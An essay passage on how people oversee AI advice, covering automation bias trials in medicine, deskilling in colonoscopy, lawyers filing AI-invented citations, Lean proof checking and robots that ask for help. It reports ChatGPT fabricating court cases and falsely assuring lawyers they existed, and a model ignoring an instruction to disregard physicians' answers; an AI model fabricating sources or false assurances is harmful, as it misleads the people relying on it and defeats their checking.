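Training is the obvious remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional references and recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations, while the other half received recommendations into which the researchers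 had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases.

Physicians who received error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The flawed-advice group received advice without errors in half of its cases, so the effect on the other half was probably about twice as large. Consulting the advice was optional, and about 70% of the participants chose to do so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

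This doesn't show that the training was useless, because the trial had no untrained group. Physicians without the course might have done worse still.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the result is the ordinary effect of wrong information, which makes physicians reason worse, and that it matters little whether the information comes from a machine. Some good evidence supports this view. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and lost a similar amount of accuracy in both cases.

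The 14-point difference also overstates the harm from bad advice, because the comparison group had good advice on all six cases, which may well have raised its scores. Only a third group without any AI could have separated the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

The reason physicians adopt an AI's errors matters little for deciding whether a person should have the final say. Even if they are as likely to accept a colleague's mistake as a machine's, they still accept the machine's. The reason matters more for choosing a remedy. Warning people about machines might be enough if the problem were too much faith in them, but if wrong information misleads people whatever its source, they need separate evidence about the case in front of them.

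### Judging before seeing the advice

One way to get separate evidence is to make people reach their own conclusion before the AI's advice can influence them. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about the case themselves.

In the heart-sound experiment, Schlicker and colleagues tested whether it helps people to judge a case before seeing the AI's recommendation. Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they answered. The others classified the sound, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. Judging first gave no overall benefit. In the last block, where the AI was wrong on every case, the people who judged first got 52% right and the others got 65%. Anyone who switched to the AI's answer in that block gave up a correct one. The researchers had predicted a gap in the opposite direction, but with only 24 people in each group,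 the gap they found might not reappear in a repeat of the experiment.

Answering first doesn't protect people much if they are quick to abandon their answer. In the Anthropic trial, too, analysts who had already stated a preference often dropped it when the agent argued for the other option.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared using AI before and after giving an answer among 70 American physicians. They worked through up to six written cases with a specially prompted version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other group answered first, using conventional references, and then pasted their answers into the system. The system could then show where the physician and the AI disagreed and criticise each diagnosis.

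| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional references only | 75% |
| Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's view | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's view first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both ways of using the AI were clearly better than not using it. The three-point difference between them could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6), and neither group's score was clearly different from the AI's. The trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points or more, so the order in which physicians saw the AI's view could still have a smaller effect. On the most practical part of the test, the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's view first scored 8.9 points higher, a difference less likely to be due to chance.

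This trial had no planted errors, so it is weak evidence about whether judging first helps people catch them. With an AI this good, anything that makes physicians defer to it more will tend to raise their scores. Among physicians who judged first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's view and fell in 12.

The 2024 trial in which access to GPT-4 barely helped used the same cases. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to their more structured way of working. They may be right, but about a third of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one.

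When physicians judged first, their answers also influenced the AI, even though Everett and colleagues had instructed it to ignore them when making its own assessment. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had access to them, compared with 3% when it did not. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore record the physician's answer without showing it to the AI.

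Recording a physician's first answer is still useful, even if it doesn't make people better at resisting bad advice. With that answer, the AI's proposal and the eventual diagnosis on file, a hospital can calculate *d* and *f* for its own staff. It can also send disagreements to a second physician, as in the confirmation tree, so that the person who settles them hasn't already taken a side.

### Explanations

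*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors. They ought to, because bad reasoning should be easier to recognise than a bad answer. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026, but the figures here are from the preprint.

In the first experiment, 623 members of the public looked at photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Everyone judged 12 photographs with and without an AI that was right about ten of them. Some people saw only the AI's prediction and how confident it was. Others also saw a heat map of the areas behind the prediction, similar photographs with the same label, or a written explanation from a language model. The table gives the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points:

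| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Rows with larger gains when the AI was right also have larger losses when it was wrong, and in each row the loss is about 1.6 or 1.7 times the gain. So the explanations made people follow the AI more, but hardly helped them tell when to follow it.

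Following the AI more was still worthwhile on average, because it was right 83% of the time, compared with about 70% for people alone. If the effects in the table stayed the same with a different AI, written explanations would do better than a bare prediction as long as that AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A company that measured only average accuracy would choose the written explanations, even though they would make each of the AI's mistakes more harmful.

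One case suggests why people found the explanations so convincing. The AI had mistaken an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation given was that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles are asymmetrical too. A person who checked the explanation against the photograph would have seen the mismatch, which would have seemed to confirm the wrong diagnosis.

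The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without help and about 33% of the time with the AI. They gained most from the prediction alone and least from written explanations, though in the preprint this difference could be due to chance. HospiMedica International's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports the same pattern from the published version.

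The AI's wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. This is probably partly right, since medical students deferred to the AI more often on the same task. But the physicians got only about one case in nine right, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Resisting the AI's wrong answer also doesn't help the patient if the physician would have been wrong anyway.

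Xu told MIT, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". The evidence that explanations can mislead beginners is stronger than the evidence that they can help experts. Written explanations brought the physicians' confidence more into line with their accuracy. That could be useful if it led them to seek a second opinion when they were unsure, but the experiment didn't give them that option.

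Xu and colleagues also varied whether people saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own. People who saw it first were somewhat more likely to be right only when the AI was right, but most of these differences were not statistically significant. By the end, accuracy was about the same in both groups.

### Warnings about a particular case

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a later trial by Qazi's group, tested a more specific warning than a general reminder that AI makes mistakes, which doesn't help a physician decide which answer to doubt. 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's overall record on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with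 a green, amber or red light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is some of the most direct evidence that anything helps people deal with wrong advice, though the trial can't show whether the benchmark record or the lights raised the scores.

However, the lights came from other AI systems, so software was helping to catch the errors. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for software to catch, because the researchers added them to the recommendations by hand and the three other models would have had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. When a case is difficult for every model, all of them may get it wrong and the light may be green. A green light could then make a physician less likely to notice the error.

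### Feedback about outcomes

People can also learn when to trust an AI by finding out afterwards who was right. Without that information they have to rely on their own confidence, which is a poor guide. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports a trial in which 82 physicians diagnosed three rheumatology cases. Half of the physicians used an AI that European regulators had cleared for medical use. With its help, their share of correct diagnoses rose from 22% to 33%, the same as the AI's own accuracy. Their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, leaving them more overconfident than before. The AI saved them a lot of time, but the physicians who worked without it did no worse, getting 35% of diagnoses right.

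In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis of people working with AI and found that only ten gave participants the right answers as they went along. In a typical experiment, people worked through about 30 cases in a single session without practice or feedback, so they had little chance to learn where the AI tended to fail.

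Synergy, the difference between how well a person and an AI perform together and how well the better of the two performs alone, averaged −0.17 standard deviations in experiments without feedback and +0.12 in those with it. Neither average is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, with synergy at −0.31 without feedback, a clear loss, and +0.30 with it. This may be because explanations at first merely persuade people, and become useful evidence once people have seen what kind of explanation tends to come with a wrong answer.

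This idea is promising, but its support is fairly thin. Only 24 results came from experiments with both feedback and explanations. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Berger and colleagues describe their results as correlational.

Feedback is also much easier to give in an experiment, where the researcher knows every answer and can reveal it at once, than in a clinic or a court, where the answer may come years later or never. Organizations can get around this by mixing in old cases with known answers and telling reviewers afterwards how they did. Airports similarly test X-ray screeners by adding images of weapons to pictures of real bags. If some of the old cases come with wrong AI advice, reviewers also meet errors more often, which makes it easier to stay alert.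 The practice takes staff time, and a hospital has to make sure nobody mistakes a test case for a real patient.

### Whether skill lasts

These remedies all assume that the reviewer could do the job without the AI. Bainbridge doubted that this would remain true for long. Operators who only monitor a machine get out of practice, yet they have to take over when something unusual happens, which demands more skill than the routine work did. Bainbridge also pointed out that many of the people who monitored automated plants in 1983 had learned by running them manually, and that their successors wouldn't have that experience.

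The best-known evidence from medicine comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after it was introduced.

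Before they had the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the months afterwards, the rate on days without the AI was 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

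The study was observational, though, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations of the kind studied nearly doubled. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

The results from the days with AI fit this explanation quite well. On those days doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before the AI was introduced. If lost skill were the only cause, one might expect a tool that usually raises detection to make up for more of the drop. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall, so the additional misses, if there were any, were probably mostly among less dangerous growths.

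A Norwegian trial from 2026 found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted the share of patients in whom doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

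| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed clearly better or worse once the AI was gone than before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but the study didn't show that they learned anything lasting from it.

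The two studies don't necessarily conflict. When the researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. Because the trial counted only larger polyps, it could have missed a decline in finding small ones.

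Bainbridge's worry about the next generation applies more directly to doctors who learn with AI from the start. The evidence about them so far is mildly encouraging but very limited. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI went on to perform better colonoscopies than those who learned without it, but the study included only six doctors.

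None of these studies measured the most important skill for supervising an AI, spotting what it misses while it is running. The breast-screening experiment came closer. The same readers found 71% of the cancers the AI missed when they worked without it and 39% when they worked with it, so they could still see these cancers but seem to have searched less well when the AI was on. More practice without the AI may do little to improve that search, even if it maintains their ability to work alone.

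Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that wasn't acceptable. In Poland, doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of patients on days without AI and 25.3% on days with it, so doctors who practise without AI on real patients may miss some adenomas it would have marked. They could avoid this risk by practising on recordings of past examinations with known results.

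## Experts who check an AI's answer against its sources

A doctor who doubts an AI's verdict on a heart sound has little to check it against except their own judgment. An expert whose AI names its sources can also read those sources. An AI can write a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer, as the melanoma experiment showed, but it can't change the text of a court judgment or a published trial.

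The arrangement looks safe mainly because checking a source is much quicker than finding it. A lawyer may need hours to find the right precedent among millions of judgments, but only a minute to look up a case by name. The lawyer also knows what a plausible answer looks like, and the answer has no effect until they sign the document that contains it.

Judging an answer by whether it sounds plausible is less reliable than it seems, because language models learn to produce plausible text. When a model invents a legal case, the case will usually have a realistic name, court and date. An expert may spot a ridiculous citation by instinct but has to look up the others.

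### From existence to omission

The expert first needs to check that the source exists. This is quick and has a yes-or-no answer, but the expert has to look somewhere other than the AI. In a 2023 American lawsuit, ChatGPT told two lawyers that the cases it had invented "indeed exist" and were in reputable legal databases, according to the reference article *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*. AI can also invent other kinds of sources. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports on police testimony that ChatGPT made up. The lawyer could have discovered this by checking the trial record.

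The expert then has to read the relevant passage to see whether it supports the AI's claim. This takes longer, and people are more likely to skip it once they know the source is real. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who cited real cases but attributed nonexistent quotations to them. When someone pointed this out, the lawyer only deleted the quotation marks, so the filing still misdescribed what the courts had decided. This lawyer led the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees in using AI.

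Even a real source that supports the claim may be out of date or carry little authority. In law, a higher court may have overturned the judgment, or the judgment may come from a court whose decisions don't bind the judge hearing the case. In medicine, a journal may have retracted the study, or a newer guideline may have replaced the one the AI cites. Databases can flag most of these problems, though an expert still has to decide how much weight a source deserves.

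Important omissions are the hardest errors to check for. The other checks all start from an item on the AI's list, so they can't reveal a case that is missing from it. A lawyer can verify all 20 citations and still lose because of a twenty-first case that goes the other way. To find that case, the lawyer has to search independently, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

A partial search can give a rough idea of how much the AI missed. Suppose the AI lists 20 relevant cases, and a colleague who hasn't seen the list finds ten, eight of which are on it. If the two searches were independent, the AI found about 80% of the relevant cases. That implies about 25 in total, so the AI missed about five, and the colleague found two of those. The real total is probably higher, because both searches will tend to find the famous cases and miss the obscure ones.

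Courts have a further safeguard because the opposing lawyer has every reason to look for the missing case, while a doctor who asks an AI for the evidence on a treatment has no opponent to check the answer.

### When checking saves time

Using the AI saves work only if prompting it and verifying its answer take less time than searching unaided. If *p* is the time spent on prompting, *n* the number of citations, *v* the time to verify each one and *s* the time for an unaided search, the condition is:

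*p* + *nv* < *s*

Suppose a lawyer would need six hours to research and read 20 cases unaided. With an AI, the lawyer spends 20 minutes on prompts and gets 20 citations. Each case takes one minute to look up, eight to read and two to check for later rulings, or 11 minutes altogether. The whole job takes four hours instead of six.

A 90-minute search for missing cases would cut the saving to half an hour. If two of the 20 citations were also false and each took 20 minutes to replace, the lawyer would finish ten minutes later than without the AI. These times are illustrative, but reading would probably take up most of the total in any realistic version, because the lawyer has to read the cases whether or not the AI finds them.

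A lawyer may therefore be strongly tempted to cut corners, since confirming only that the 20 cases exist would take 40 minutes and seem to save more than five hours.

A busy lawyer might also check only a sample. If two of the 20 citations are false and the lawyer picks *k* of them at random to check, the chance of missing both false ones is:

(20 − *k*)(19 − *k*) / (20 × 19)

| Citations checked | Chance of missing both false ones | Chance of finding both |
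|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 5% |
| 10 | 24% | 24% |
| 15 | 5% | 55% |
| 20 | 0% | 100% |

A sample is more useful if a single false citation prompts the lawyer to check all the rest, but checking five citations turns up a false one only 45% of the time. Sampling doesn't suit a court filing because one invented case can discredit the lawyer, whereas a factory can tolerate a few defective screws per box.

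### The legal record

*Mata v. Avianca*, the lawsuit in which ChatGPT generated fake cases and then false assurances that they were real, was the first well-known case of this kind. Two New York lawyers representing an injured airline passenger filed a document that cited at least six nonexistent decisions. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the decisions, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies that ChatGPT had also generated. The judge called the legal analysis in one of them "gibberish", so the lawyers could probably have spotted the fakes by reading them, even without a legal database.

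The sanctions order in *Roberto Mata v Avianca Inc* (Southern District of New York, 2023) accepts that lawyers may use reliable AI tools but holds them to a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of what they file. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty and made the lawyers write to every judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. He found bad faith largely because of how the lawyers behaved after others had raised the problem.

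In England, the High Court considered two such failures together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). In one, a junior barrister had cited five fictitious cases, which the solicitors called "cosmetic errors". New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reports that an earlier judge could not establish that AI was to blame but still referred the legal team to their regulators and made them pay costs. In the other, a solicitor had relied on the client's research, and 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The High Court decided against contempt proceedings for either lawyer. But New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that it told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure everyone understood their duties.

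More experienced lawyers have since made the same mistake. In 2026 a senior prosecutor cited an invented case to the High Court. The Guardian, quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), understands that the case came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a £16 million dispute between two oil companies in which a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had made up.

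The fullest count of such decisions is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that the French lawyer Damien Charlotin compiles from referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. The database had 712 cases in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

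Many of these cases involve no expert. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database's 1,492 American entries in October 2026 and attributed 885 to people representing themselves and 587 to lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected British incidents to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers.

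Most of the American lawyers escaped serious punishment. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries and an order to pay money in 158, with a median of $3,000. The largest amount, $110,204, came in a case where the lawyers had deleted the fake citations but kept the legal claims that rested on them. One federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. Like the judge in *Mata*, several courts wrote that they would probably have been more lenient if the lawyers had been candid. A lawyer may still win despite false citations, because some were "right on the merits", as Charlotin told AFP in Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs*.

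Even so, the simplest check is worth doing. If a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour, spending a minute looking up a citation costs $5. If an invented case would cost the lawyer $3,000, then by the earlier rule for when review is worthwhile, the lawyer should look up any citation less than about 99.8% certain to exist. Any harm to the client would raise that threshold.

The database can't show how often expert checking fails, because nobody knows how many lawyers used AI and filed accurate documents, and a lawyer who finds a false citation and deletes it leaves no record. In most of the recorded failures, people didn't check the AI's answer, rather than checking it and being fooled. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer who had the final say over a filing but left the checking to the AI. After learning that a draft contained fabricated quotes,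 the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented.

The record also contains almost nothing about omissions. Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, lists the database's categories as invented cases, false quotations, misrepresented cases and outdated ones. A judge can look up the material in a filing, but would have to research the question from scratch to notice an omission.

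### How often the tools are wrong

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first half or so of the fourth. Charlotin credits the decline mostly to better AI and doesn't consider the total very high. Lee still considers the problem significant and had expected the technology to solve it by now.

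Part of the decline may be due to delays in finding cases. Excluding 2026 cases, the database now lists 944, about 230 more than it contained at the end of December 2025. Charlotin evidently found many of the older decisions months later, so the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too.

Direct tests of legal research tools give a better idea of the error rate. In the best-known one, a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Varun Magesh and colleagues found that such tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers. These tools retrieve real documents and base their answers on them, so the error was often that a real source did not support the claim. Even at the lower rate, a lawyer who asked five questions would have had about a 61% chance of getting at least one hallucinated answer, if the errors were independent. Magesh's group tested the tools in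 2024, and current ones may do much better. But in an April 2026 case involving a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a research tool sold to lawyers, an American appeals court warned that the risk remains even with products from trusted legal companies.

A model that lacks an answer can decline to give one or guess, and a guess creates more work for whoever checks it. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. In November 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The lowest rate was 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini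 4.

A rate of 59% means that a model gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not to 59% of all questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly, at 79%, and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. About 12% of its answers were therefore wrong, and 9% were partial or refusals. Its rate was about 57%, but it gave between six and seven right answers for every wrong one.

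This is a large improvement in a year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test, the best models' net scores were barely above zero, and the firm has since removed many of the easier questions. But a model that usually answers correctly and often guesses when it can't is hard to supervise, because its user gets used to right answers and has little to help spot the wrong ones. A more cautious model would leave the expert more to look up, but the expert would know where to start. The test measures recall, so a tool that searches for its sources may guess less.

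There is less evidence on whether tools leave things out, and some of it is discouraging. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about computer code because it more often omitted key facts. An expert who checked only the facts in the model's answers would not have noticed these omissions.

### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, experts can hand over most of the checking to a program. Lean is a computer language in which a mathematician or an AI writes out a theorem and every step of its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks whether each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. Nobody has to read every line of the proof, however long it is.

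A person still has to check that the theorem as written matches what they meant. For example, the claim that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by two can be stated as "for every number *n*, there are two primes larger than *n* that differ by two." If the author forgets the words "larger than *n*", the numbers 3 and 5 satisfy the condition for every *n*. Lean would accept this one-line proof because it is valid for the statement the author wrote.

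So the expert needs to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which are usually far shorter than the proof. The expert should also check the list of assumptions, which Lean can print, in case the proof assumes something it was supposed to establish. The kernel doesn't assess whether a theorem is worth proving, and it will certify a true statement even if it interests nobody. A person therefore still has to choose the question, even if the AI finds the whole proof.

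Lawyers can borrow only part of this method. A program can look up whether a case exists and compare a quotation with the original word for word, and Charlotin has built an automated checker for references. Whether a judgment supports an argument is harder to check automatically, because the two sides often dispute exactly that. Omissions also matter more in law than in mathematics. One overlooked judgment can defeat a legal argument even if every citation is correct, whereas an overlooked theorem cannot invalidate a valid proof.

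## Cleaning robots and other machines that ask a person for guidance

A lawyer has to check every citation an AI provides because the false ones look much like the real ones. The lawyer would have less to check if the AI could separate its doubtful answers from its clear ones. Some machines work roughly this way. They act alone on clear cases and hand a case to a person when they are too uncertain to act by themselves, which is called referral.

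### Why a cleaning robot can't learn everything by trial

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to explain how AI might cause accidents. Such a robot could learn by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and repeating those that earn a high score. If its designers award points only for cleaning quickly, the robot may knock over a vase that is in its way. The designers can deduct points for broken vases, but they can't list everything else in an office that the robot might damage. Trial and error is a reasonable way to learn the best mopping stroke, but the robot should not put a wet mop into an electrical socket to learn what happens.

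The robot also has to decide what to throw away. It should bin a sweet wrapper but put aside a phone that somebody may have dropped. Asking the staff whether they have lost anything is a useful check, but the robot can't do it very often, as Amodei and colleagues point out, so it needs a rule for when to ask.

Language models have made part of this problem easier, since they learn from text that wet mops should be kept away from sockets, but they still make dangerous plans. *CAPSafe* (2026), a test for household robots, records hazards caused by versions of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its scenarios, the danger of an action depends on the properties of the object involved, so a robot can cause harm with a normal action.

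### How a robot can decide when to ask

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, describe a method called KnowNo for such cases:

1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, then proposes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
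2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, which gives each option a probability.
3. The software discards every option whose probability is below a threshold.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The threshold is hard to set because a model that gives its answers a 90% probability may be right much less often. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the threshold from the model's record on past cases. People label the right option in each past case, and the software scores the case as 1 minus the probability the model gave that option. A high score therefore means the model gave the right option a low probability.

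With *N* past cases and a target error rate of *ε*, the software sorts the scores from smallest to largest and picks the one at position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up. For 100 past cases and a 10% error target, the position is 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, so the software picks the 91st score. If a new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 101 places in the combined order. The chance that it is no higher than the 91st old score is therefore at least 91/101, or just over 90%.

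Suppose the 91st score is 0.80. The right option then had a probability of at least 0.20 in at least 91 of the 100 past cases, so 0.20 becomes the threshold:

| Probabilities of the options | Options that pass | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.15, 0.10 | One | Acts |
| 0.48, 0.42, 0.10 | Two | Asks |

This mostly matches common sense. But if the options have probabilities of 0.43, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.19, only the first passes, so the robot would act on it even though it is more likely wrong than right according to the model's probabilities.

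A robot that is right 90% of the time at each of five independent steps will complete all five only 59% of the time. To make the error target apply to the whole task, Ren and colleagues treat each task as one case and score it by the step at which the model gave the right option its lowest probability.

### What the guarantee leaves out

In the example, the options that pass will include the right one in at least 90% of new cases, on average. If the person always answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen step, at least 90% of tasks will succeed. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because the robot then asks more questions rather than failing more often.

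The guarantee covers only cases like the past ones. A robot that learned its threshold in an office has no guarantee on a factory floor, one of the situations that Amodei and colleagues worried about. Even in the same office, the 100 past cases may be unusually easy. For any one set of 100, the true success rate would typically be between 84% and 95%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a slightly stricter threshold, so that the promised rate would hold for 99% of the sets they might have drawn.

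The 10% is also an average over all cases, including those where the robot asks. Suppose the robot handles 1,000 cases, asks about 600 and acts alone on 400. All 100 permitted errors could fall among the 400, so the robot would be wrong in a quarter of the cases where it acts alone. That error rate matters more than the 10% to an owner who wants to leave the room.

The guarantee also treats putting a block on the wrong side of a bowl and putting a metal bowl in a microwave as equal errors. A designer could demand a much lower error rate for dangerous tasks, but that takes more data. For an error rate of one in 1,000, the formula needs at least 999 past cases. With fewer, it requires a score beyond the end of the list, so every option passes and the robot always asks for help. For one in a million, it needs almost a million labelled cases.

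### How much help the robots needed

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, and on a mobile robot that handled objects in an office kitchen. They compared it with a simpler rule that treats the model's probabilities as accurate and adds options until their total probability passes a set level. They tuned the simpler rule to choose the right plan as often as KnowNo did, so that they could directly compare how much help the robot asked for with each method.

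| | Sorting toy food | Kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
| Right plan without any help | 41% | 62% |
| Right plan with KnowNo | 76% | 87% |
| How often KnowNo asked | 58% of steps | 67% of tasks |
| How often the simpler rule asked | 72% of steps | 81% of tasks |

KnowNo therefore needed help 14 percentage points less often in both experiments than another method of deciding when to ask. In simulations with the most ambiguous instructions, it reduced help by up to 24% compared with that method. The sorting robot still asked at least one question in 92% of trials. The kitchen robot asked 67 questions per 100 tasks, which produced 25 more correct plans, or one for every 2.7 questions.

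The kitchen robot also completed only 76% of its tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The follow-up paper *LBAP* (2024) addresses a related problem by combining the language model's confidence with an estimate of whether each step is feasible.

Newer models should need less help than the 2023 ones in these experiments. When the researchers switched to GPT-3.5, which did worse on the multiple-choice questions, the method still reached its target but asked for help in 86% of cases. But even a perfect model has to ask or guess if someone says "put the yellow block next to the green bowl" and cares which side it goes on, because the answer depends on what the person wants, as it does when a patient chooses between treatments.

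### Weighing a question against a mistake

Suppose answering a question takes 20 cents' worth of an employee's time, and the employee always knows the answer. If throwing away someone's phone costs $500, the robot should ask before binning anything with more than a one in 2,500 chance of being a phone. If the worst outcome is a missed patch of floor that costs 20 cents to clean later, the robot should never ask.

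There is often a better option than asking or guessing. The robot can put an object it is unsure about in a box, which takes almost no effort and lets the owner decide later. For the mop and the socket, the designer can forbid the action, since no office needs a robot to do it. Asking a person is most useful for the many hazards that nobody thought to forbid.

Unnecessary questions also become a burden as they accumulate. Lee notes in a student essay, *The Future of Human-Machine Interaction*, that a robot that constantly asks for help becomes a hindrance. People with too many questions to answer may stop reading them properly.

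When the person can be wrong, the decision to ask should also depend on how likely they are to be right. KnowNo uses only the machine's certainty, while learning to defer, another approach in machine learning, also estimates the person's accuracy on this kind of case. The earlier rule for when a review is worthwhile then applies case by case, so the system should refer a case only if the person's advantage in accuracy, multiplied by the loss from an error, is greater than the cost of asking.

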